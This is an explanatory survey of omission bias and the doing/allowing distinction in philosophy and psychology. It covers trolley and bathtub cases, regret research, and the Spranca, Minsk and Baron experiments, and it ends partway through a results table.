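# Omission bias, action and intention: moral principles beyond adding up outcomes in human judgement

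## Utilitarian aggregation and the philosophers' case for other principles, to 1989

In the psychology of moral judgement, omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than a failure to act that does equal harm. The American psychologist Jonathan Baron and his colleagues brought the term into use around 1990, and by then philosophers had argued for some 25 years over whether this judgement is a mistake. "Act–omission asymmetry" is a more neutral name, since "bias" implies an error. A related dispute concerns harm as a means. Many people think it worse to use someone's death to reach a goal than to reach the same goal knowing that someone will die as a side effect.

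In this literature, a commission is bringing about an outcome by doing something, and an omission is letting it come about by not doing something one could have done. Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, gave a pair of cases that later writers keep returning to. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies. He drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to inherit in the same way and also plans to drown his cousin, but as he enters the bathroom he sees the boy slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones is ready to push the boy's head back under if necessary, but the boy drowns without his doing anything, while he watches.

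### Adding up outcomes

Utilitarian aggregation means ranking options only by the sum of good and harm to everyone affected. In the wording of Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, utilitarianism tells us to choose the option with the best overall consequences. As a formula, let uᵢ(x) stand for how well person i fares if outcome x comes about. With n people, the value of the outcome is

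W(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x)

and a utilitarian prefers one option to another exactly when its outcome has the higher W. (If the outcomes are uncertain, each value counts in proportion to its probability.)

The formula gives the same total for both bathtub stories because W depends only on the outcome, and in both the child is dead and the cousin is rich. If, for illustration, the child's loss counts as −100 and the inheritance as +5, the total is −95 for Smith and −95 for Jones. Other numbers would change both totals equally. The calculation leaves out whether Smith's hand was on the boy's head. Baron and Goodwin point out that the scale has no natural zero, so "harm" and "good" are only relative terms, and a life taken and a life not saved make the same difference to the total.

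Anyone who wants to rank the two men differently must therefore either find another consequence that differs, such as a precedent or a family's extra grief, or bring in a rule about some feature of the choice besides its consequences. Philosophers call such a rule a deontological principle. It need not be absolute, since other rules or bad enough consequences can outweigh it.

### Double effect, and Foot's alternative

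Few readers object to judging Smith and Jones equally, but adding up outcomes conflicts with most people's judgement in other cases. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, set out some of the cases that have troubled people since. The driver of a runaway tram is heading towards five men working on the track and can only steer onto another track, where one man is working. In another case, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent man and has him executed. The driver and the judge can each save five people by an act that kills one, yet most people think the driver should steer and are appalled at the idea of the judge framing the man. Similarly, doctors may withhold a scarce drug from one patient who needs all of it in order to save five who need a fifth each, but they may not kill a healthy man for his organs.

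Catholic moralists had an explanation, the doctrine of double effect. A person directly intends the ends he aims at and the means he takes to reach them. If he merely foresees a side effect, he intends it only "obliquely", in Jeremy Bentham's term. The doctrine sometimes permits a person to bring about obliquely what he may not directly intend. The judge needs his victim to die, and if the hanging failed he would have to make sure the man died some other way. The driver would be glad if the man on the track escaped by finding a foothold in the tunnel wall. A person can still be guilty of harm he only foresees. Foot counts merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous as murderers, just like gravediggers who might hand out the same oil to get more work.

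Foot had once found the arguments for double effect conclusive, but a hospital example shows why she changed her mind. Five patients will live if the staff manufacture a certain gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot be moved. His death would be only a side effect, of no use to anyone, yet it still seems wrong to make the gas. Foot concluded that the important distinction is between avoiding injury and bringing aid. We have a negative duty not to injure people and a positive duty to help them, and the negative duty is generally stricter. The tram driver faces a conflict between negative duties, so he should do the least injury he can. The doctors with the scarce drug must choose between aiding one patient and aiding others. The judge would have to injure one man to aid five, so his negative duty conflicts with his positive duty.

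In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot later explained this in terms of sequences of events. A person does harm if he starts the sequence that leads to it, or keeps it going when it would have stopped. He allows harm if he lets a sequence run that did not begin with him. Foot compares two rescues. In the first, a party driving to save five people from the tide has to leave one person elsewhere to die of some other danger. In the second, that person is trapped on the road, and the party can reach the five only by driving over him. In both cases one person dies and five are saved, but nearly everyone accepts driving on in the first and rejects it in the second. The principle behind these judgements is now called the doctrine of doing and allowing. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, formulates it as the claim that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

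Foot noted that the distinction between doing and allowing is close to the one between commission and omission, but not identical. An actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance by an omission. Switching off a respirator is an action, though she thought it morally indistinguishable from allowing the patient to die. Psychologists have mostly tested the distinction between commission and omission, while philosophers have mostly defended the one between doing and allowing. The two distinctions coincide in most of the stories that both groups use, but evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

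Double effect survived Foot's article, but it remained hard to say what counts as part of a person's aim. Foot imagined cavers who dynamite a fat man blocking the exit and then protest that they intended only to blow him to pieces, not to kill him. Quinn's (1989) paper on double effect, *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoided this problem by dropping the requirement that the agent intend the harm itself. It is enough that the agent directly intends to affect someone in a way that will in fact bring harm. Quinn argued that such choices are harder to justify because the agent presumes that the victim is available for his purposes. Psychologists later tested a version of the idea as the "intention principle".

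### The switch and the footbridge

The two cases that experimenters borrowed most often come from Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen and its driver has fainted. A bystander can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge case, the trolley is again heading for five people, and the only way to stop it is to drop something very heavy in its path. A very fat man is leaning over the railing of a footbridge above the track, and shoving him off would stop the trolley. In both cases, acting would kill one person and save five. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, but everyone she had asked about the footbridge said that one may not push the man.

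Thomson devised the switch case as an objection to Foot. A tram driver who does nothing kills five people, because he is driving into them, whereas a bystander who does nothing only lets five die. So if killing one were always worse than letting five die, the bystander would have to leave the switch alone. Foot replied that turning the trolley diverts a fatal sequence rather than starting a new one. On her view, we may divert a flood towards fewer people, but we may not start a flood to put out a fire. Thomson similarly proposed that one may redirect an existing threat from many people to fewer, provided the means do not themselves infringe anyone's rights. Turning a trolley meets this condition, but toppling a man off a bridge does not. She admitted she could not explain clearly why there should be such an exemption.

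Double effect seems to sort the two cases more neatly. The five would die if the fat man vanished, so his body is the means of saving them, but they would still be saved if the workman on the side track vanished. Thomson replied with a case in which the side track loops back to the main line, so that the workman's body is now needed to stop the trolley before it reaches the five. She could not believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference. Readers who feel that it does can keep double effect, and some people did tell her they felt more uneasy about the loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Thomson also changed her mind about the original case in 2008, deciding that the bystander may not turn the trolley, since few of us would turn it onto ourselves.

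Comparing the switch and footbridge cases reveals less about omissions than their fame suggests, because both offer a choice between acting and not acting. They differ instead in whether the victim is used as a means, whether the agent touches him, and whether the threat moves to the person or the person to the threat. A difference in people's answers does not show which of these features they are responding to.

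### The case against the distinction

Rachels meant his bathtub story to prove that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral weight. Its two cases match in every detail except that Smith kills the child and Jones lets him die. If that difference mattered in itself, Jones would have behaved less badly than Smith. Rachels argued that he did not, since both men acted for gain and wanted the same death, and "I only let him die" is no defence. He concluded that when real killings strike us as worse, the reason is something else, usually the motive. His target was a 1973 statement by the American Medical Association that condemned mercy killing but accepted stopping treatment. He pointed out that for a man dying in agony of throat cancer, stopping treatment may mean a slower and more painful death.

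Philosophers have attacked every step of this argument. Scott Hill, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argued that the cases are not exactly alike, because Jones could have either killed or merely let die, while Smith never had the milder option. Frances Kamm questions whether the two men are equally bad. She thinks we could permissibly kill Smith, but not Jones, if that would bring the child back. Intuitions about a case like that seem too weak to support much. The argument is most vulnerable in its inference from one pair of cases to all cases. Shelly Kagan, himself a critic of the distinction between killing and letting die, observed in 1988 that this inference assumes moral factors simply add up, so that a factor with any weight must make a difference in every pair. The factors might instead multiply or combine in some other way.

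Foot replies that Jones had a strict positive duty to a drowning child, so he broke one serious duty while Smith broke another, and the two breaches may well be equally bad. Quinn, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that the doctrine is about what it takes to *justify* harm. He compares the right against police entering one's home with the right against ordinary citizens entering it. The right against the police is easier to override, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse.

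Suppose, for example, that saving two lives is enough to justify letting one person die, but only saving at least a hundred justifies killing one. Smith and Jones save nobody, so neither is justified. If five lives could be saved, as in Foot's two rescues, letting one person die would be justified but killing one would not. The bathtub cases cannot reveal this difference because nobody is saved in them. They do show that killing is not always worse than letting die, but Rachels claimed that they showed more.

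Tooley's *An Irrelevant Consideration* gives an example that is harder to dismiss because nobody in it is wicked. A machine contains two children, John and Mary. If you push a button, John dies and Mary lives, and if you don't, Mary dies and John lives. Tooley would flip a coin. If that isn't possible, he thinks it makes no difference whether you push. His general principle is that starting a harmful process is no worse than intentionally refraining from stopping it, given the same motive and no other morally significant consequences. He insists that one can hold this without being a consequentialist. Helen Frowe, in a reply to Tooley, describes the traditional objection that anyone who accepts the principle in every case must equate actions that are intuitively different. Kamm reaches the opposite verdict from Tooley in a trolley case that has the same structure as his machine but five people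 on each track. She says a bystander is clearly required not to turn the trolley.

Jonathan Bennett was the most systematic critic in the English-speaking debate. His 1966 article *Whatever the Consequences* considers a woman in labour who will die unless the doctor crushes her child's skull, though the child will live if the doctor lets her die. Bennett asked why operating counts as killing the child when not operating doesn't count as killing the woman. He argued that some of the usual features of a killing matter morally, such as whether the agent expects the death or aims at it, but that these are the same whether or not the doctor operates. He thought nobody could seriously consider the remaining features important.

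Bennett (1980), in *Morality and Consequences*, then tried to say exactly what remains. Suppose a vehicle is rolling towards a cliff, and John either kicks away a rock that would have stopped it or fails to put a rock in its path. Only a tiny share of the ways John could move his body at that moment would dislodge the rock, so if he kicks it away, the vehicle falls because of something he did. If he fails to place one, the vehicle falls because of something he did not do, since almost any other movement would also have let it fall. Bennett thought it obvious that having more alternatives with the same bad result could not lessen the blame. That is hard to disagree with, but his account may not capture the distinction people care about. It makes keeping perfectly still a positive contribution to an explosion if any movement at all would have prevented it, and Quinn objected that a man who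 keeps still in such a case seems only to allow the blast. If Bennett has drawn the distinction wrongly, showing that his version has no moral weight does little to show that the ordinary one has none.

Peter Singer and R. M. Hare, both utilitarians, reached Bennett's conclusion more directly. If only consequences count, it does not matter how they come about. The argument is valid, but it gives people who doubt its premise no reason to accept its conclusion.

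### The case for it

The most ambitious defence is in Quinn's (1989) paper on doing and allowing, *Actions, intentions, and consequences*. It starts from Foot's man trapped on the road. If killing him were no harder to justify than letting him die, others would be allowed to run him over whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose. When he stood to lose more, they would have to spare him, but only because of the size of his loss, not because he refused. Quinn argues that if the man's say never settles what others may do to him, his body is not his in any interesting moral sense. It seems "to belong to the human community", to be used where it does most good. Something is a person's own, morally speaking, only if their say over what others do to it can sometimes override others' greater needs. So if people's bodies are to be their own, rights against harm must be stronger than rights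 to aid.

Quinn's argument accounts for the road and spare-parts cases without appealing to motive, and it gives a reason for a pattern that Foot had mostly just described. Its weak point is the last step. Frances Howard-Snyder objected in 2002 that some rights must take priority because people's claims conflict, but Quinn's reasoning doesn't show why these should be rights against harm rather than, say, rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard has tried to close this gap. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, my body is mine only if others may not harmfully intrude on it and I need not keep it constantly at their service. This requires both a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it, which together make up the doctrine.

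A utilitarian can still reject the premise and argue that our bodies are at everyone's disposal, but that we should act as if they were not because the habit has good effects. Woollard warns that this view is harder to accept than it appears. Without a moral difference between doing and allowing harm, either we may kill to protect our personal projects, as we now let strangers die to protect them, or we must make constant sacrifices to save strangers. Singer would accept the sacrifices, but most people would not. Their reluctance could come from principle or convenience.

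### What the word "bias" assumes

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) carried the dispute into psychology with the experiments in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. Relying on arguments by Bennett, Singer and Hare, they assumed that omission and commission do not differ morally when other things are equal, so they called people's tendency to judge them differently a bias. By "bias" they meant a way of thinking that keeps us from achieving our goals, including altruistic ones, and that someone may not acknowledge even after reflection. No experiment could show that the tendency was an error in this sense, because they had already assumed that it was. A follower of Quinn could interpret the same answers as people applying a sound principle. Spranca and colleagues conceded part of this, noting that people might judge better on the whole by respecting the distinction consistently than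 by trying to calculate.

However, Quinn's defence covers only some of the judgements called "bias". It concerns what can justify harm, so it does not support blaming Smith more than Jones when neither has any justification.

Before asking whether the asymmetry is an error, an experimenter must make sure that people are responding to the omission and not to something that usually comes with it. People who fail to act often do not know what will happen, while people who act usually do. Harmful actions also tend to come from worse motives, and they take more effort, which suggests stronger intention. Tooley adds that saving someone can require sacrifice or risk, while refraining from killing rarely does, and that a person nobody helps may still survive. In some famous examples, acting also sets a precedent. If we shoot one political prisoner because a dictator threatens to shoot ten if we don't,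 we teach dictators that such threats work.

Spranca and colleagues tried to hold intention, knowledge and outcome constant, to make the difference in effort trivial, and to avoid cases that depend on precedent or on anyone's autonomy. They also showed each person both versions side by side, because someone who read only about the action would probably imagine a more determined wrongdoer. A harder difference to remove, which they admit in a footnote, is that a harmful action may be better evidence of bad character than a harmful omission. Someone asked how immoral *Smith* is, rather than how wrong his act was, might therefore reasonably judge him more harshly.

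## Regret over actions and the first moral experiments, 1982 to 1991

Psychological research on omissions began with regret over financial decisions. In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two shareholders. Paul owned shares in company A and considered switching to company B, but decided against it. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Both men now own shares in A and find out that they would have been $1,200 better off with shares in B. When 138 people were asked to choose which man felt greater regret, 92% chose George, as Feldman reports in *What is normal?* (2019).

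Psychologists call this the action effect. People react more strongly to an outcome produced by acting than to the same outcome produced by not acting. In the shareholder story, the reaction is regret. Landman extended the finding to good outcomes in 1987, with stories about jobs, courses and holidays. People expected more regret after an action that failed, and more joy after one that succeeded, than after inaction with the same result.

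Kahneman and Dale Miller explained the effect in 1986 with norm theory, which holds that people react to an event by comparing it with the alternatives that come to mind, and that normal alternatives come to mind most readily. People usually find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they never did. George only has to picture himself leaving his shares alone, while Paul has to picture a transaction that never took place. The better outcome is therefore more vivid for George, and his loss hurts more. Success should likewise feel better when it follows an action, because the disappointing alternative is easier to picture.

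In another of Kahneman and Miller's examples, Mr Jones almost never picks up hitch-hikers and Mr Smith often does. Each gives a man a ride and is robbed. Of 138 people, 88% expected Jones to feel more regret, because he had acted out of character, but 77% expected others to criticise Smith more severely. More regret can therefore go with less blame, and a finding about one does not establish anything about the other.

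### What later tests of the regret effect found

The regret effect soon became a standard result. Feldman, Kutscher and Yay (2020), in *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making*, quote a 1995 description of it as "the clearest and most frequently replicated finding" in research on regret. They also point out that Kahneman and Miller, in explaining the effect, never said why doing nothing should be normal.

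If people regret actions more than inaction because acting is less normal, the difference should shrink or reverse where people expect action. Feldman and Albarracín had tested this with social norms in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, and Feldman later compared three kinds of norm. In one experiment, 231 students in Hong Kong imagined a society that prizes either action or inaction. Two football coaches in that society have both just lost 4–0, or both just won 4–0. One replaces three players, the other keeps his team as it is, and both lose the next match 3–0. The students rated who felt more regret on a scale from 1 (definitely the coach who did nothing) to 6 (definitely the coach who acted). When the society prized action and the first match was a defeat that called for a change, the average was 2.81, meaning that students tended to attribute more regret to the coach who did nothing.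 The same manipulations had no detectable effect on judgements of joy.

Over four experiments, norms about what a person usually does, what the situation calls for and what society approves each changed the answers by 0.51 to 0.85 standard deviations. That supports norm theory, though a paragraph saying that everyone in a society values action gives people a strong hint about what to answer. Evidence for the theory's wider claim about exceptions and routines is also good. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) successfully replicated three classic experiments in a sample of 684 people. *Impact of past behavior normality*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled difference in regret of 1.98 standard deviations between exceptional and routine behaviour when people saw both cases together.

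"Action" in these stories can mean doing something or changing an earlier choice, and George does both. *Status-quo and omission bias* (Ritov and Baron, 1992) separated the two and found, in a sample of 20, that action mattered rather than change. *Impact of Actor’s Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action* (Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub, 2023) varied the starting point in stories about shares, courses, jobs and parties during the COVID pandemic, and analysed the answers of 162 Iranians. When the characters already held shares or had a job, and acting meant switching, people expected regret to be 0.58 standard deviations higher after action than after inaction. When the characters started with nothing, and acting meant buying a first share or accepting a first job, the difference was only 0.16, too small to distinguish from zero. The corresponding differences for joy were 0.72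 and 0.49.

Other evidence on joy is less consistent. Sepehrinia and colleagues note that two later projects found little or no action effect for good outcomes. One possible reason is that when things go well, people rarely wonder what else might have happened. In a 1990 experiment by Gleicher and colleagues, the effect for good outcomes matched the one for bad outcomes only when the story spelled out the alternative.

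The wording of the question raises a more serious doubt about the 92%. Kahneman and Tversky asked who felt greater regret, and people who think the two men feel much the same will probably name George if they have to choose. Ioannis Evangelidis and Manissa Gunadi ran seven preregistered studies on this, published as *How elicitation procedure shapes beliefs about others* (2023). When people could answer that both characters felt the same, or when the researchers drew attention to that answer, most stopped attributing stronger feelings to the one who acted. According to *Do we really feel stronger emotions when we act?*, an article from Evangelidis's business school, Esade, people who consistently expected stronger feelings after action were a minority in six of the seven studies. The Iranian study is compatible with this. Its five-point scale had "the same amount" in the middle, and the average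 answer for characters who switched was 3.51, only half a point above the midpoint.

*The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (1994) reported that people regret actions more in the short run and inactions more in the long run. When people looked back on their biggest regrets, they named things they had failed to do. Richardson and Gilovich (2023) found the same pattern in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*. Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman's 2022 replication with 988 Americans had more mixed results. According to the news site Silicon Canals, three of the four original studies they repeated gave the expected pattern, with smaller effects, but the study of people's own recent and lifelong regrets did not.

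No pooled estimate of the regret effect settles these differences. Yeung and Feldman planned a meta-analysis, and Chambers (2022) approved its protocol for the reviewing platform Peer Community in Registered Reports in *Charting meta-analytic evidence for the action-effect*. In 2024 Yeung and Feldman were still asking colleagues for unpublished data, in a notice on the European Association of Social Psychology's website titled *Meta-analysis on action-effect*. There they treat regret as a separate subject from omission bias and moral judgement.

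### From regret to moral judgement

Spranca and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that had directly compared moral judgements of actions and omissions. In that study, from 1986, Sugarman found that people thought active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia. But many of his questions could be read as questions about the law or medical codes, and there may be good reasons for these to treat the two differently.

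Research on regret gave Spranca and colleagues one reason to expect people to judge actions and omissions differently. If actions amplify feelings, a harmful action should seem worse than a harmful omission, and a helpful action should seem better than a helpful omission. An apparent bias against harmful actions might therefore be part of a general tendency to react more strongly to actions than to omissions. People who read a stronger intention into actions would show the same pattern, because they would give more blame for intending harm and more credit for intending good.

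Loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, leads to a different prediction. Suppose two outcomes differ in value by D, a loss counts λ times as much as an equal gain (with λ greater than 1), and people take doing nothing as their reference point. The four cases then come out as follows:

- worse outcome by action: a loss, −λD
- worse outcome by omission: a gain forgone, −D
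- better outcome by action: a gain, +D
- better outcome by omission: a loss avoided, +λD

With D = 10 and λ = 2, the harmful action scores −20 and the harmful omission −10. The helpful action scores +10 and the helpful omission +20, so the omission scores higher in both pairs.

| Explanation | Bad outcome | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Actions amplify feelings (norm theory) | action worse | action better |
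| Actions suggest stronger intentions | action worse | action better |
| Loss aversion, with inaction as reference point | action worse | omission better |

Spranca and colleagues also suspected that people discount a person's part in causing harm when another cause is obvious, as it usually is with omissions. People might also apply a rule of thumb, such as "failures to act are usually thoughtless", even when the person has plainly thought about the decision. Because these mechanisms can operate together, the experiments could show that an explanation was insufficient but could hardly show that it played no part.

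### The tennis player and the witness

For Experiment 1, Spranca and colleagues recruited 57 University of Pennsylvania students with signs around campus. They paid the students by the hour, so that nobody had an incentive to rush, and had them write their reasons in examination booklets.

In one story John, a good club player, is about to meet the professional Ivan Lendl in the final of a tennis tournament. The winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. At dinner the night before, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John keeps quiet, knowing that a warning would change Ivan's mind. In a third, Ivan has already ordered Italian dressing and John persuades him to switch to the house dressing. In all three, Ivan gets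 a stomach ache and John wins. Three more endings repeat these choices, but Ivan wins anyway. The students rated John's morality in each ending from 0 (not immoral at all) to −100 (as immoral as possible in the situation).

In the other story, Ellen sees a car accident that was the fault of Lyle, a man from her town. To protect him, she either tells the police that the other driver, Peter, failed to stop, or tells them nothing. The police charge Peter in some endings and Lyle in others.

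In the tennis story, 37 of the 57 students (65%) rated every omission as less bad than the matching actions, and only one rated an omission as worse. In the witness story, 39 (68%) rated the omissions as less bad, and nobody rated one as worse. Among those who made a distinction, the average gap was 27.6 points on the 100-point scale, with a range of 1 to 70. Spranca and colleagues counted cautiously, recording no distinction if someone explained the gap by a difference in motive, such as Ellen possibly keeping quiet out of shyness.

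The answers about compensation were similar. If Ivan sued John, 34 students would have made John pay more for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, 14 would have made him pay the same, and 7 would have awarded nothing. A few people, 8 in the tennis story and 6 in the witness story, also rated the same behaviour as worse when the plan succeeded than when it failed. All of them judged actions more harshly than omissions in the same story. They may have focused mainly on the person's visible behaviour and its outcome, and given little weight to what the person wanted.

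Many students explained their ratings by saying that John caused less when he said nothing. Of the 26 who judged his actions more harshly and answered the questions about causation clearly, 22 said that he played a larger causal role when he acted and that this justified their ratings. Of the 15 who made no moral distinction, 9 said his causal role was the same and that this was why. The connection is strong, but the students rated John's morality first and answered the questions about causation afterwards. Some may have found in causation a respectable reason for a judgement they had already made. Five of the 15 also thought that John's causal role differed and still judged him equally immoral, so seeing a causal difference was not enough. (Psychologists later developed fuller theories of this link.)

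Spranca and colleagues accept that these students' answers may fit the everyday meaning of "cause". They argue that this meaning is wrong for morality, where the question is whether another available option would have led to a different outcome. John could have prevented the stomach ache by speaking up, just as he could have prevented it by not recommending the dressing.

Other students appealed to rules, saying that John had no responsibility to warn Ivan, or that Ellen had a right to mind her own business. One wrote that John "doesn't plant the seed" but just lets it grow. Several condemned Ellen's lie without counting silence as a lie. This points to a weakness in the stories as tests of omission alone, because a person might object to deception without having a general view about acting and not acting. Lying to the police breaks a separate rule, and recommending a dish to someone you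 want to make ill abuses his trust in a way that silence perhaps doesn't.

### When people agree that the intentions are equal

In Experiment 1, John may seem less determined when he keeps quiet. For Experiment 2, with 36 people, Spranca and colleagues therefore rewrote the endings to make clear that the character would have acted. John is about to recommend the house dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Ellen is about to blame Peter when she hears one policeman do so and the other agree. The researchers asked directly whether the character's behaviour was equally immoral in both endings and whether the intention differed.

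In each story, 33 of the 36 people said the intention was the same whether the character acted or kept quiet. Of these, 10 still thought John was more immoral when he acted, and 5 thought the same of Ellen. Nobody thought either of them was more immoral for keeping quiet. Of the 35 people who saw equal intentions in at least one story, 12 thought acting was worse at least once.

Some people therefore still show the asymmetry even when they say that the intentions match. It is much less common than in Experiment 1, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the earlier majority depended on assumed intentions, because Spranca and colleagues also made other changes. They stopped telling people how the story ended, and they replaced the numerical ratings with a question about whether the two endings were equally immoral. Raising the possibility of equality can itself make people more likely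 to choose it, as Evangelidis and Gunadi later found in research on regret.

One person judged John equally immoral in both endings, writing that immorality lay in his intentions. But this person added that "blood on the hands" came from deeds, and that John had less of it when Ivan ordered for himself. Someone who makes this distinction can agree with Rachels about how bad a man is and still think the deed itself matters.

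### Three men or two

Experiment 3 tested whether people who condemn harmful actions also give extra praise to helpful ones. The same 36 people read about Sam, a mechanic who is alone in a switching station when a train starts to roll down track 1. He can send it to track 2 or leave it. Men are working at the bottom of both tracks, three on one and two on the other, and will probably not hear it coming. Sam's choice puts one group at risk, and there are four endings:

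- 3-by-omission: the train is heading for three men and he leaves it
- 2-by-action: the train is heading for three men and he switches it towards two
- 2-by-omission: the train is heading for two men and he leaves it
- 3-by-action: the train is heading for two men and he switches it towards three

People ranked Sam's behaviour in the four endings from best to worst, with ties allowed. Of the 32 people who gave usable answers, 21 ranked 3-by-action below 3-by-omission, and none ranked them the other way round. For the two endings with two men at risk, 10 people ranked the action higher and 9 ranked the omission higher.

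A little algebra shows why this counts against an explanation by intention alone. Let q be the size of the good or bad in an outcome, with "two men at risk" counting as +q and "three men at risk" as −q. Suppose people multiply this by the strength of intention they see, s for actions and t for omissions, where s is greater than t. Then 3-by-action scores (s − t)q below 3-by-omission, and 2-by-action scores (s − t)q above 2-by-omission. The extra blame and the extra praise are equal. Now suppose that people also subtract a fixed amount k for acting at all:

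extra blame for 3-by-action = (s − t)q + k

extra praise for 2-by-action = (s − t)q − k

The penalty adds to the blame and reduces the praise. If intention fully explained the judgments, k would be zero, and about as many people should show only the extra blame as show only the extra praise. But 12 people showed only the extra blame, and one showed only the extra praise. Norm theory's amplification of feelings also predicts similar numbers, so it cannot fully explain the judgments either.

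Exaggeration may still explain part of the result. Nine people showed the full pattern, ranking 2-by-action highest and 3-by-action lowest. In their comments, such people compared each action with what would have happened otherwise, so that Sam saves a life in the first case and needlessly endangers an extra man in the second. Another nine ranked both actions below the matching omissions. Some of those who consistently ranked the actions lower objected that by switching, Sam chooses who will die.

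The argument has a gap because it treats two men at risk as a good outcome. That is reasonable when the comparison is with three, but people who saw only two men in danger might consider both outcomes bad. Both actions would then look worse when people assumed a stronger intention, as they do in the answers of those nine people.

The nine who ranked both actions lower did not necessarily want Sam to leave the train alone, either. The endings 2-by-action and 2-by-omission come from different situations, and in the second Sam has no reason to touch the switch. When the train is heading for three men, he chooses between 2-by-action and 3-by-omission. Five of the nine preferred switching in that case, two ranked the options equal, and two thought it better to leave the train on course.

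### Fifteen per cent against twenty

In Experiment 4, 48 people made the decision themselves. Only their own intentions were involved, so they could not excuse an omission by imagining that the person responsible had more innocent intentions.

They imagined an infection with a 20% chance of causing permanent brain damage. A procedure would certainly prevent this, but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. They rated doing nothing and giving the treatment on a scale from −100 to 100, and did so as a physician deciding for a patient, as the patient, and as a public health official deciding for many patients. Three more cases reversed the percentages, so that treatment was the riskier option. These were the average ratings:

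| Who decides | Do nothing, 20% risk | Treat, 15% risk | Do nothing, 15% risk | Treat, 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | −38.0 | 53.4 | 62.9 | −51.5 |
| Patient | −34.9 | 48.8 | 60.5 | −51.9 |
| Official | −38.4 | 45.6 | 62.1 | −68.1 |
| Average | −37.1 | 49.3 | 61.8 | −57.2 |

The first two columns of ratings are for one choice and the last two are for the other. Each option carries the higher risk in one choice and the lower risk in the other, so averaging its two ratings cancels out the effect of risk. Doing nothing averages (−37.1 + 61.8) / 2, or about 12, and treatment averages (49.3 − 57.2) / 2, or about −4. The 16-point difference measures how much lower people rated an option for being an action. It was 11 points for the physician, 14 for the patient and 23 for the official, though the differences between roles could easily be due to chance.

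Raising the risk from 15% to 20% lowered the options' average rating from about 56 to about −47. This drop of 103 points was about six times the difference between the ratings for acting and not acting.

Few people disliked action enough to favour a more harmful omission. When treatment was safer, each of the 48 people compared it with doing nothing three times, and they rated the more harmful omission higher in only 19 of the 144 comparisons (13%). When doing nothing was safer, they favoured the more harmful treatment in 3 of 144 comparisons (2%). Ten people leaned towards harmful omissions and one towards harmful actions.

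Those 19 comparisons are still the clearest conflict with utilitarian aggregation in the series. Among 1,000 patients, doing nothing would leave about 200 with brain damage and treatment about 150, so an official who preferred to do nothing would accept about 50 extra cases. One participant admitted that treatment carried slightly less risk, but wrote that "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". Another saw some merit in letting nature take its course. Others felt it was better to do something than to wait passively. Baron and Ritov were finding a similar reluctance to act in decisions about vaccines at the time.

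Some evidence suggested that people took inaction as their reference point. Leaving aside cases where both options got zero, they rated doing nothing exactly zero 18 times and treatment 7 times. Spranca and colleagues still thought that loss aversion could not explain why anyone would prefer the more harmful omission. That is true if people compare overall outcomes, as in the calculation with D and λ. But people might weigh the harm that treatment causes separately from the harm it prevents. If they count the harm it causes double, the 15% risk from treatment counts as 30%, which is worse than the 20% risk from the infection. This kind of loss aversion could explain the 19 choices, but because such choices were rare, few people would be weighing the risks so unequally.

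### Which features carried the difference

An action usually differs from an omission in several ways at once. In Experiments 5 and 6, Spranca and colleagues tried to find out which of these differences mattered to people. They wrote seven stories in which "you" do something wrong and, where possible, varied one feature while keeping the rest the same.

In one scenario, you are a soldier who wants to avoid a difficult mission, so you make sure that a radio message doesn't arrive. In the two omission cases, you either notice that the antenna points the wrong way and leave it, or you are blocking the antenna with your body and stay where you are. In the two action cases, you either step away from an antenna that works only while you stand beside it, or you turn a working antenna in the wrong direction. If you hadn't been there, the message would still have been lost in the cases where you leave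 the misdirected antenna or step away, but not in the other two.

Another story tested whether a person seems less guilty when the harm also has another cause. You are angry with a neighbour whose parked car has faulty brakes. In one ending you take away a rock that would have stopped the car from rolling downhill, and in the other you push the car yourself. A story set in a shop tested whether movement matters. The cashier either credits $100 to your account by mistake and you say nothing, or puts the $100 on the counter and you pick it up.

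The 27 people in Experiment 5 rated the endings and explained their ratings in their own words. In Experiment 6, people saw a list of possible reasons and marked which ones mattered. The table shows how many people judged the expected ending worse when the two endings were supposed to differ only in the named feature. Where it gives two numbers, each is for a different pair of endings.

| What made the ending worse | Experiment 5 (of 27) | Experiment 6 (of 20) |
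|---|---|---|
| It would not have happened without you | 14 and 14 | 7 and 7 |
| You moved | 12 | 5 |
| There was no other cause | 9 | 4 |
| You could do it again and again | 9 | 2 |
| There were few ways to bring it about | 5 and 9 | 1 and 0 |
| Others could have detected it | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody else shared the responsibility | 4 and 3 | 1 and 1 |

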